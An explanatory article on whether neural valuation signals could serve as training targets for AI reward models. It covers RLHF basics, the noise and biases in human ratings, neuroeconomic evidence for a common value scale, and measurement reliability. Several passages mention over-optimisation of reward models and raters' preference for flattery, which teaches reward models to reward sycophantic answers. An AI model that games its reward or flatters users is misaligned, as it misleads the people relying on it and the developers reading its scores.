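# Could neural valuation signals serve as a training target for reward models?

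## What is a reward model, and why consider training one on brain activity?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. During training, the system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers fit the reward model to predict the judgements of people who rate outputs or, more often, pick the better of two. Here, "ratings" refers to both kinds of judgement.

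Neuroeconomics, which combines neuroscience, psychology and economics to study decisions, has another way of finding out what people value. Researchers record brain activity while people choose between snacks, gambles or sums of money, and look for a neural value signal, which is activity that rises and falls with subjective value. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular person at a particular moment, as inferred from choices, bids or ratings. Developers could train the reward model to predict the neural signal, either instead of ratings or alongside them.

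### From comparisons to a trained system

Suppose a person reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and prefers A. The reward model r gives each answer a number. A standard assumption, which goes back to work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, ties those numbers to the choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, states it in the usual form:

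P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that people will pick A with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. During fitting, the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a pick of B moves the scores closer together by much more than a pick of A moves them apart. Many thousands of these adjustments produce the finished reward model.

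The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. The difference reflects how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. If 73% of people pick A, the fitted difference is about 1 whether they care deeply or barely at all, because pairwise choices omit some information, including strength of feeling.

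The next step is to train the AI system itself, which the literature calls the policy. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the typical objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually a copy of the system from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers of a certain kind, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. Training the policy to maximise those scores can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or gets worse. The whole procedure is called reinforcement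 learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the same comparisons.

### Reward models in 2026

Reward models fitted to human picks used to be the centre of post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on a great deal of text into a usable assistant. They are now one part of it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, names reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the primary stage. A verifiable reward is one that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution. RLHF follows as a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

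For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, developers increasingly write down what they want. A rubric is a list of criteria for a given prompt. Another AI model scores the answer on each criterion, and a weighted sum of those scores is the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. A constitution is a broader set of principles, meant to apply to all prompts, that an AI model can use to critique and compare answers. Anthropic says the post-training of its September 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, aimed at the values in such a constitution.

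Human judgement is still part of the process, though often indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used a publicly available reward model for its RLHF stage and collected no new human labels. Reward models have also changed in form. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model trained on human preference data that gives its verdict as text. It uses this kind because such models seem to generalise better than plain Bradley–Terry models.

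*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. A neural target is unnecessary when a machine can check the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. The remaining candidates are tone, tact, taste, advice and moral judgement, where training still relies on ratings even though ratings are weakest there.

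### What is wrong with ratings

People are only moderately consistent when they judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If all the comparisons were equally close, a person who picks their favourite with probability 0.8 on each occasion would make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Judgments this consistent are a usable signal, but ten people is a very small sample.

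Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same thing in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They searched for pairs of near-identical exchanges that one person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, about a fifth, yet the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. These figures can both be true if the annotators with the most pairs were also the most consistent. One annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

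Raters also disagree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, with ties allowed. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. In some of those cases, one expert must have called a tie where the other saw a narrow win. But even when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Agreement is higher in other datasets. *TaP* (2025), for example, reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on a sample of 300. The level of agreement evidently depends on the task, the raters and how ties are treated.

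Common practice then hides much of the disagreement. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing methods keep only the winning answer, so they treat a 3-to-2 vote just like a 5-to-0 vote. The pairwise formula can reflect the disagreement if it is given all five votes, and would fit a 3-to-2 split with a modest gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores.

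These are mostly problems of noise, and more raters would help. Other faults bias ratings in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues mention time pressure, which encourages snap judgements, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones. The best-measured fault is a preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, both for hypothetical situations and in live conversations. In a user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI with a deliberately objective manner got a mean trust rating of 3.73, against 4.26 for the unmodified baseline, and also scored lower on satisfaction. A reward model fitted to such ratings learns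 to reward flattery. A more accurate measure of how much people enjoyed an answer may well not fix this, since they presumably did enjoy the flattering ones.

### The case for measuring valuation itself

The proposal assumes that a rater's brain evaluates the answers and that clicking "A is better" is a compressed and distorted report of that evaluation. The idea is to skip the report and train on the brain activity itself. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) uses B(t) for a person's brain activity over time, A(t) for their observable actions, including ratings, and B*(t) for what a scanner records of B(t). Voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so A(t) is a "filtered projection" of B(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains parts of B(t) that never reach A(t), and that training could use them. He calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain.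 He works at a neurotechnology company, Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, so he has a stake in whether it works.

Brain activity, B(t), almost trivially contains more information than the rating, A(t). The weak point in the argument is that the brain recording, B*(t), also loses information. It can add something useful only if it keeps information that the rating loses.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, although they write about ratings, not brains. They argue that decades of behavioural research show that people often have no settled preference before someone asks. People form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or answer to be cooperative while holding no view. The annotator who gave "Hello" three wildly different scores probably had no fixed value for the greeting to report. In cases like that, even a perfect brain recording would capture a preference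 being formed, and would be just as unstable as the ratings. The proposal works only if people have a stable valuation to record, and probably also requires that valuation to be comparable across very different goods, as the common-currency hypothesis of neuroeconomics holds.

"What people value" is also ambiguous, and economists and philosophers distinguish several senses. A stated preference is what people say they want. A revealed preference is what their choices imply when those choices have real consequences. A considered preference is what they would endorse after reflection and with good information. A writer might say she wants blunt criticism of her drafts, keep paying for an assistant that praises them, and conclude after a year of rejections that a mixture would have been better for her. Most ratings of AI outputs are stated preferences, since raters don't have to live with the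 output they choose. In neuroeconomics experiments, participants often do receive the snack they choose or pay the amount they bid. Validating a brain signal against such choices ties it to revealed preference, but not to considered preference.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of what neuroscience might contribute to safe AI, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to using brain data, but insist that someone must first find a niche where it beats behavioural data. They think it could do so either by costing less per bit of information or by holding information that behaviour cannot reveal.

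On cost, they compare the best reported rates for reading information out of living human brains with a benchmark of 10 bits per second, the estimated ceiling for a wide range of overt behaviour. Functional MRI reached about 7 bits per second for decoding text, and the optical method fNIRS reached 0.08. EEG reached 1.3 for free spelling and nearly 17 when users looked at flickering symbols, but the survey discounts the higher figure because that method in effect tracks gaze. Functional MRI comes within a factor of two of the benchmark, but it needs dedicated rooms, technicians and refrigerants for the magnets, while crowdsourced clicks are cheap.

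The comparison is rough in both directions. A rater who spends a minute choosing between two long answers supplies at most one bit, which is under 0.02 bits per second and far below 10. The brain-reading rates come from tasks like spelling and text decoding, so they measure information about words rather than about how much someone values something. Finding out how many bits per second a scanner delivers about valuation would take a separate measurement.

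The remaining possibility is information that behaviour cannot reveal. The survey's list offers possible examples, including moral judgements, complex emotions, long-term decisions, and states such as motivation, trust or sycophancy, where researchers want to know whether the inner state matches the outward behaviour. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration of fine-tuning on brain data that bore directly on AI safety.

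### What the three methods record

Research on how the brain represents value focuses mostly on two regions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and its activity often tracks subjective value. The ventral striatum, a deep region that includes the nucleus accumbens, responds to expected and received reward. Their locations make both regions hard to measure from outside the head.

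| Method | What it records | Speed | Spatial detail | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen, inside a large magnet | One image every second or two; the blood response peaks about five seconds after the neural activity | About 2–3 millimetres | The whole brain, including the ventral striatum; the signal weakens in parts of the vmPFC, near the air-filled sinuses |
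| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages from electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres, because the skull smears the signal | Mostly the outer cortex; deep regions poorly |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Changes in blood oxygen, from light shone through the scalp | Several samples a second, but the same slow blood response | About 2–3 centimetres | Cortex within roughly two centimetres of the scalp; the ventral striatum not at all |

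None of these methods records value directly. An fMRI image, for example, is a grid of small cubes, each reflecting the combined blood supply of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. To get a score from a recording, researchers train a decoder, a model that turns recordings into labels or numbers. Its training examples need known answers, which usually come from people's choices or ratings, so the method still depends on behaviour.

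These trade-offs count against the proposal. Only fMRI measures the ventral striatum well, and it requires a person to lie still in a scanner. A reader may also get through a sentence or more in the five seconds before the blood response peaks, so it is hard to tell which claim in an answer changed the signal. EEG could time the reaction to a single word, but a developer could not be confident that the reaction came from a value region. A large pool of raters could plausibly wear only EEG caps or fNIRS headbands, which would limit the developer to whatever traces of valuation are detectable near the brain's surface.

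### Value is not the same as surprise

Even in the right region, a rise in activity can mean two different things. The brain's reward system is known above all for a signal called the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Reinforcement learning uses a slightly fuller version:

δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Here R is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total future reward expected from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected or when the outlook improves, so a promising first sentence can produce a positive error before any reward arrives. Mineault and colleagues describe the match between this error and the firing of dopamine neurons as one of the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience, and note that human imaging studies have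 found prediction errors in the ventral striatum.

The signal also responds to things other than food and drink. Young songbirds memorise a tutor's song and practise matching it. Their dopamine neurons fire in bursts when an attempt sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. This is mildly encouraging for finding a similar reaction to good prose, because it shows that the signal can depend on a learned, internal standard.

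But a prediction error is a poor measure of value. If a user expects an answer worth 9 on some scale and gets a 9, the error is zero. If another user expects a 3 and gets a 5, the error is +2. A reward model trained on these errors would rank the 5 above the 9. Its scores would also drift, because users would expect more as the AI improved, and answers of the same quality would then score lower. In the laboratory, researchers can vary expectation and outcome independently to see which one a brain region's activity tracks. But nobody has set or measured the expectations of someone reading a chatbot's answers, so a developer who recorded a rise in ventral striatum activity would not know whether the answer was good or only better than expected.

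## Does the brain represent value on a single common scale?

A reward model may have to score recipes, poems and advice about a divorce. Brain activity would be a natural source for those scores if the brain put such different things on one scale. According to the common-currency hypothesis, it does. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines a common currency as one continuous dimension that represents how good or bad each alternative is overall. A ranking doesn't qualify, because it can put a holiday above a sandwich without showing how much better the holiday is.

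Part of the appeal of a common scale is theoretical. People trade food against money and money against free time every day, and Sripada asks how they could do this without one. With 100 kinds of goods, a brain that stored a separate exchange rule for every pair would need 4,950 rules, and would have to revise 99 of them whenever the value of one good changed. With a common scale, it would need only 100 values. That efficiency is some reason to look for a common scale in the brain.

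Researchers use the phrase "common scale" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the same brain region responds to many kinds of goods. A stronger claim is that the same pattern of activity encodes their value, so that a decoder trained on responses to snacks would also work on responses to money. The strongest is that this activity causes people to choose as they do.

### How an auction reveals what something is worth

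To look for value in the brain, researchers first need a number for what each item is worth to each participant. Asking participants directly is unreliable because people consistently overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023, *Economic value in the Brain*). Many experiments therefore use an auction that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described in 1964.

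Suppose a participant has $5 to spend and bids on a chocolate bar that is worth $3 to her. A computer then draws a random price from $0 to $5. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she gets the bar and pays the drawn price, which may be well below her bid. If her bid is lower, she keeps her money and doesn't get the bar.

Her best bid is $3. Her bid determines whether she buys the bar but not how much she pays, so bidding low can't get her a lower price. If she bids $2 and the price comes out at $2.50, she misses a bar she would have bought. If she bids $4 and the price comes out at $3.50, she has to pay 50 cents more than the bar is worth to her.

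The auction rewards honest bids, but only weakly. If every price from $0 to $5 is equally likely, a bid of b dollars earns her an average benefit of (3b − b²/2)/5 dollars. That peaks at 90 cents when she bids her true value of $3, and a bid of $2 or $4 earns 80 cents, so a tired participant who is a dollar off loses only 10 cents on average. Newton-Fenner and colleagues add that people's sense of uncertainty or competition can shift their bids, and that the auction can fail to reward honesty when the item is itself a lottery. Advice is somewhat like a lottery, since the reader doesn't know whether it will work.

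Researchers then use the bids to fit a line for each small cube of the brain image: signal = baseline + slope × bid + noise. If the slope is reliably above zero across participants, activity in that cube rises with value.

### The same region responds to many goods

In a 2009 experiment, Vikram Chib and colleagues studied how 32 people valued snacks, trinkets and sums of money. The participants bid outside the scanner and made choices inside it. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Mallio, Buoso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants' choices agreed with their earlier valuations, and that one area of the vmPFC tracked willingness to pay for all three.

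Such an overlap is only limited evidence of a common scale, because the area might respond steeply to snacks and only slightly to money. Equal activity would then not mean equal value. A better test uses exchange rates. If someone is indifferent between a snack and $2, both should produce the same activity on a common scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher ran such a test in 2011 with hungry volunteers who chose among risky offers of money or food. Both the vmPFC and the striatum had an area that tracked the value of both goods, but the two values shared a scale suited to choosing between them only in the vmPFC. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the common-scale hypothesis in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, but even they accept that activity in this part of the brain follows the exchange rate between food and money, and between money and the sight of attractive faces.

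Meta-analyses show how general the pattern is, usually by pooling the peak coordinates that each study reports and testing whether they cluster more tightly than expected by chance. In 2013, Oscar Bartra and colleagues pooled 206 publications found by searching for "fMRI" and "reward". Value-related activity converged on the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies towards the back of the brain's midline. A different set of regions, including the insula, seemed to track how important an option was.

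A meta-analysis by John Clithero and Antonio Rangel found the same core regions as Bartra's but divided them differently. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) compares the two. Bartra's results suggest one system for all kinds of reward, while Clithero and Rangel found some evidence of a gradient within the vmPFC, with concrete rewards such as food towards the back and abstract ones such as money towards the front. Acikalin and colleagues suspect that small differences in study selection or statistical tools explain the disagreement. Text is a very abstract reward, so if the gradient is real, a decoder built from responses to food might be reading the wrong part of the vmPFC.

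Both meta-analyses mixed auctions with gambling tasks, pleasantness ratings and simple receipt of rewards. Newton-Fenner and colleagues included only studies that used the auction, which left 24 studies with 731 participants and 190 peaks. The largest cluster was in the vmPFC, and 17 of the 24 studies (71%) contributed to it. Only five studies contributed to the left ventral striatum cluster and four to the right. The vmPFC result held both for the 16 studies in which people bid inside the scanner and for the eight in which they bid outside it, so the activity doesn't depend on the act of bidding.

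The studies pooled by Newton-Fenner and colleagues cover foods, trinkets, music and consumer products. Their analysis shows that value signals appear in the same place across studies of different goods, but it does not test whether a single person's brain scores those goods on one scale. From Chib's experiment, for instance, they included only the trinket results, for variety.

### The same pattern can encode different values

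Even within one small area, separate cells could encode the value of snacks and the value of money, yet appear as a single signal in a scan. A stricter test is to train a decoder to tell high value from low value in one kind of trial, then try it on another kind. If it still works, the two kinds must share at least part of their neural code for value.

Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tried this across sight and hearing. In each trial, 26 people chose between a certain 10 shekels and a lottery, whose prize and odds they either read on a screen or heard through headphones. Shuster and Levy worked out each person's attitude to risk from their choices, and calculated a lottery's subjective value as

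probability × amount^α

where α below 1 means the person dislikes risk. The average α was about 0.62. For someone with that α, a 45% chance of 50 shekels has a value of 5.1, which beats the certain 10 shekels at 4.2. A 30% chance of 35 shekels has a value of only 2.7, so this person would usually take the safe money.

A decoder trained on the lotteries people read could tell high-value from low-value lotteries among those they heard, and vice versa. Accuracy averaged 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. That average is somewhat inflated because it covers only the spots in the vmPFC where decoding beat chance. The visual and auditory cortices also carried information about value, but each only for its own sense. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) also describes both value codes shared across senses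 and codes specific to one sense.

This result supports a shared code, but the signal would be weak for training. A high-or-low label that is right 59% of the time carries about 0.02 bits of information. Each decoder used only about 25 neighbouring cubes, and a better one would presumably extract more. The prize was also always money, and the experiment varied only the sense through which people learned about it.

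Evidence across different goods is more mixed. In 2013 Daniel McNamee and colleagues scanned 13 people and found a value code in the medial prefrontal cortex that did not depend on the category of the goods, as well as category-dependent codes nearby, in the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, also found that activity patterns in the vmPFC and ventral striatum contain information about both the kind of outcome a person expects and how much they value it. So if the poems in a decoder's training data happen to be better than the recipes, the decoder can score well by detecting poems instead of value.

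### Whether the activity causes the choice

Brain scans can't settle whether activity in a region causes a decision, since the activity might follow a decision that other regions have already made. Brain damage is more informative. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of evidence from people with vmPFC lesions, reports that clinicians long ago linked damage there to apathy, indecision and poor judgement, especially about economic matters. The region evidently matters for choosing, but not necessarily because it holds a scale of value, since the same damage could also disrupt memory or emotion.

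Stimulation is a more precise method. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa passed weak electrical currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. The currents disrupted the comparison between the offers without changing the value of either one. This is good evidence that the region helps to compare values, at least for juices in monkeys.

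Recordings from single neurons also give some support for a common scale. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys bundles of two rewards. As the animals consumed more, they tired of some rewards faster than others, and their choices shifted. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex shifted in the same way even though the rewards had not changed, so the responses did not merely encode which reward was on offer.

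In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) find the neuron data as a whole unconvincing. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. They argue that because a typical experiment has only three or four options, cells that encode the identity of each option would sometimes track value by chance. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml, even when the animal has never seen that combination. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had done this experiment.

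The location of the common value signal is also in doubt. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) reviews recordings from rats and monkeys in which value signals appeared in the ventral striatum before the orbitofrontal cortex or vmPFC. Value also affects activity in areas that control movement and even in the primary visual cortex. The review suggests that the brain may contain several decision systems, each with its own valuation, and that nobody knows whether these valuations always agree. The direction of the signal can vary too. *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making* (Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues, 2017) reports brain scans of macaques in which vmPFC activity reflected value as it does in humans, but in the opposite direction.

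A developer could accept some of this uncertainty, because a reward model needs a signal that predicts value, and a signal can do that without causing anything. But a signal that only accompanies valuation is more open to over-optimisation.

### Value, importance and confidence

Valuable things are also important, and people pay attention to them. Neuroscientists call this kind of importance "salience". In an experiment that uses only rewards, a brain region that responded to salience would look exactly like one that responded to value. The exchange-rate test doesn't remove the problem, since two rewards that someone likes equally are probably about equally salient.

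Experiments can separate value from salience by including bad outcomes. A $100 loss, for example, has low value but high salience. Zhang and colleagues showed 18 people shapes that predicted gains of money, losses of money, pleasant faces or electric shocks to the ankle, each at four levels. The participants rated every shape from 1 (most unpleasant) to 9 (most pleasant). Zhang and colleagues used the rating as the measure of value and its squared distance from the neutral rating of 5 as the measure of salience. Shapes rated 1 and 9 therefore have opposite values but the same salience, 16.

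In the vmPFC, activity followed value, and the effect of salience was not significant. In the ventral striatum, activity followed both. This suggests that the vmPFC signal is the better measure of value, although 18 people is a small sample and the absence of a significant effect doesn't prove that salience plays no part. A reward model trained on the ventral striatum signal might give an answer that appalled readers some of the reward meant for one that delighted them.

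Confidence is harder to remove from the signal. In a 2013 study of 20 people, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that vmPFC activity reflected both the comparison of values and people's confidence in their choice. A reader who is certain that an answer is bad could therefore produce some of the same activity as a reader who likes it.

Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which researchers made people prefer an item just by drawing their attention to it. This also changed activity in value regions, although the item's economic worth stayed the same. The regions might be encoding preference, or attention might have raised the item's value. Hayden and Niv argue that no experiment can distinguish these explanations, because researchers have no measure of value independent of what people prefer. In either case, a reward model trained on this activity might give higher scores to text with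 bold type or a striking first line because they attract attention.

### Overlap with the brain's resting activity

Some of the same regions are active when people do nothing in particular. The default mode network is a set of regions that become less active when a person starts a demanding task, and more active during daydreaming, remembering and thinking about oneself. Acikalin and colleagues compared 285 experiments on subjective value with 181 in which activity was higher at rest than during a task. Activity in the two sets overlapped in most of the vmPFC and part of the posterior cingulate. Only a small area at the front of the vmPFC responded selectively to value. The striatum was more specific to value, but Zhang and colleagues also found salience signals there.

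One benign explanation for the overlap is that judging an option often means imagining oneself with it. Acikalin and colleagues also suggest that the brain may keep track of value automatically, even at rest. And two mental processes can share a region without sharing neurons. Still, the overlap is a serious problem for scoring text. A paragraph that reminds a reader of her childhood could raise vmPFC activity whether or not it answers her question, and a dense but excellent explanation could lower it by demanding concentration. Snack experiments rarely have this problem, because a picture of a chocolate bar takes little effort to understand.

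### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv's main argument is that the brain may not need values at all. In reinforcement learning, a system can directly learn a policy, which is a set of tendencies to act. In one well-known design, a "critic" estimates how well things are going overall, and an "actor" stores a tendency to take each action. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor's tendency to take that action increases.

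Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It then always gets the most juice available, but its tendencies don't show that the third and fourth actions are equally good, or that the second is better than the first. A researcher who recorded these tendencies would find that they correlate with value, but would be wrong to read them as values.

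Some human behaviour fits this account. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one. If they had stored values, they should have picked the rewarding one, since an occasional reward is better than an occasional punishment. Their choice makes sense if they had instead learned to choose one option in each pair and avoid the other.

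Sripada replies that the brain still uses a common currency at an earlier stage, when it learns which tendencies to strengthen. This learning requires a total reward signal, which adds up food, safety and everything else in the same units. On this view, the brain might not need a common currency when it decides. Hayden and Niv accept that such learning algorithms require rewards that can be added together, but doubt that these rewards are as consistent as economists expect values to be.

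Sripada seems right about the algorithms, but the reply doesn't much help anyone who wants to train on brain signals. If the common currency operates only during learning, a scan taken while someone chooses between two answers would record tendencies to choose, and the value signal would appear later, when the outcome arrived. The outcome arrives within a second for juice but may take years for career advice, long after the scan has ended. Similarly, reward shapes the behaviour of a chatbot trained against a reward model, but the finished chatbot need not contain any record of the scores.

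Hayden and Niv also point to mental shortcuts. Someone choosing a flat may compare rents first, take the cheaper flat if the gap is large, and look at location only if it isn't. This person never works out what either flat is worth overall. Sripada accepts this about the choice itself, but argues that people use value one level up, when they pick a shortcut. Experiments have found that people change strategy as if they were weighing each one's accuracy against the time it takes. Sripada argues similarly that when two brain systems disagree and their outputs have no common unit, the brain can still compare the systems' past records and follow the one that has done better.

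This may well be correct, although Sripada calls the evidence "certainly not decisive". If so, the scale measures the value of strategies. A signal on it would show how well skimming works for a reader, for example, but not which of the two answers was better.

### Goods that may have no common measure

Walasek and Brown make a more radical objection. They argue that people compare things only with respect to a particular standard, called a covering value, and that no higher standard exists for weighing covering values against each other. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. On their view, there is no answer to whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, because "academic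 quality" is not a real quantity that both contribute to.

If that is how people's values work, the brain gains little by storing more than a ranking on each standard. But rankings combine badly. Suppose three flats rank as follows, with 1 as the best.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on more of these attributes will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. A reward model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each flat a single score, and if flat 1 scores higher than flat 2 and flat 2 higher than flat 3, flat 3 cannot score higher than flat 1.

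Walasek and Brown suggest that the brain signal reflects how well an option meets whichever covering value applies at that moment. They also cite work showing that a simple shortcut can mimic the predictions of a value-based model, so a correlation with calculated value doesn't prove that people calculate value when they choose.

Sripada answers that these critics confuse two theories. Economists use utility to summarize a person's choices, so inconsistent choices rule it out, whereas neuroscientists use value to mean a quantity that the brain assembles before choosing, through a process that can be noisy and uneven. An employer might be torn between a charming candidate and a hard-working one. Adding a second charming candidate tends to make the employer less likely to choose the first, while the hard worker's chances stay about the same. In one computational model, attention drifts between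 charm and diligence while evidence builds up for each candidate. When attention is on charm, the two charming candidates divide the choices that the first would otherwise have won. The model produces this inconsistency even though it uses a common scale throughout.

Sripada's account is a good defence of the hypothesis as psychology, because it shows that inconsistent choices don't refute a common currency in the brain. But a reward model most needs a stable number for each option, and on this account the same answer could have a different value depending on its rivals and on where the reader's attention went. Context also measurably affects neural value signals.

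If Walasek and Brown are right, the brain contains no correct set of weights for combining a rubric's scores, so researchers could not find one by scanning it. Neither paper discusses this practical consequence of the disagreement.

### What a reward model would need

Reward model training compares answers to the same question, so the signal doesn't need to be a full common currency that can rank a good poem against a good recipe. A signal that tracked the relevant covering value, such as wit for a joke or accuracy for a tax question, would often be enough. The lack of a common scale becomes a problem when two standards conflict within one question, such as when one answer is kinder and another is more candid.

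The decoder does have to transfer to content it wasn't trained on, because no developer could train a separate one for every kind of request. Existing tests of transfer involve a few categories of reward, such as money and small goods, and the text in Shuster and Levy's experiment consisted of a sum of money and a percentage. A useful next experiment would be to train a decoder on snacks and trinkets, have the same people bid in an auction for answers to questions they want answered, and see whether the decoder predicts their bids.

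The signal may extend beyond snacks. Motoki and colleagues (2019), in *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, scanned 27 people and found that the ventral striatum represented the value of pleasurable and practical products similarly, which is encouraging for using the signal to score answers that are useful but dull. Vanessa Janowski and colleagues (2013) had 32 men bid on behalf of someone else, which, like giving advice, requires judging what another person would value. Activity in the vmPFC again reflected value, with input from a region involved in understanding other people.

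Moral content has been tested least. Sripada lists moral outcomes among the things that activate the value regions, along with food, faces, money and social gains, but this shows only that the same region responds. Newton-Fenner and colleagues excluded donation tasks from their meta-analysis, so the cleanest evidence includes little about giving. Environmental goods may be an exception to the usual pattern. Walasek and Brown limit their argument to everyday purchases and appointments, but note that people regard some trades, such as money for a violation of someone's rights, as taboo. An auction therefore cannot set a value for an answer that people think should not have a price.

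## How repeatably can a value signal be measured in one person?

Most of the findings so far are averages over many trials and many people. A reward model instead needs a signal that scores one answer for one reader and stays roughly the same if that person reads the answer again. This stability is called test-retest reliability, and dozens of brain-imaging studies have measured it. The estimates for reward tasks are mostly low, but nearly all of them describe how consistently a scan ranks people, whereas a reward model has to rank answers.

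### The intraclass correlation

The usual number is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, give a version that is common in brain imaging:

ICC = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1) × E)

Here k is the number of sessions, B measures how much people differ from one another, and E measures how much each person varies between sessions, leaving out any shift that everyone shares.

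Suppose three people play a gambling game in a scanner on two days. Their responses to winning are 2, 4 and 6 on the first day and 5, 3 and 7 on the second. The third person has the highest response on both days, but the other two swap places. B is 6 and E is 2, so the ICC is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. If the second day's responses had been 3, 5 and 7, the ICC would have been 1, even though every response had risen by a point. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.4 poor, 0.4 to 0.6 fair, 0.6 to 0.75 good, and above 0.75 excellent.

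### Ranking people and ranking answers

Now suppose three readers each read a good answer and a bad answer in the scanner, again on two days. Their responses to the good answer are stronger by 2, 3 and 4 on the first day and by 3, 4 and 2 on the second. The order of the readers has changed so much that the ICC is −0.5, which counts as no reliability. Yet every reader responded more strongly to the good answer on both days. This signal would be very useful to a developer even though it would be useless for diagnosing depression.

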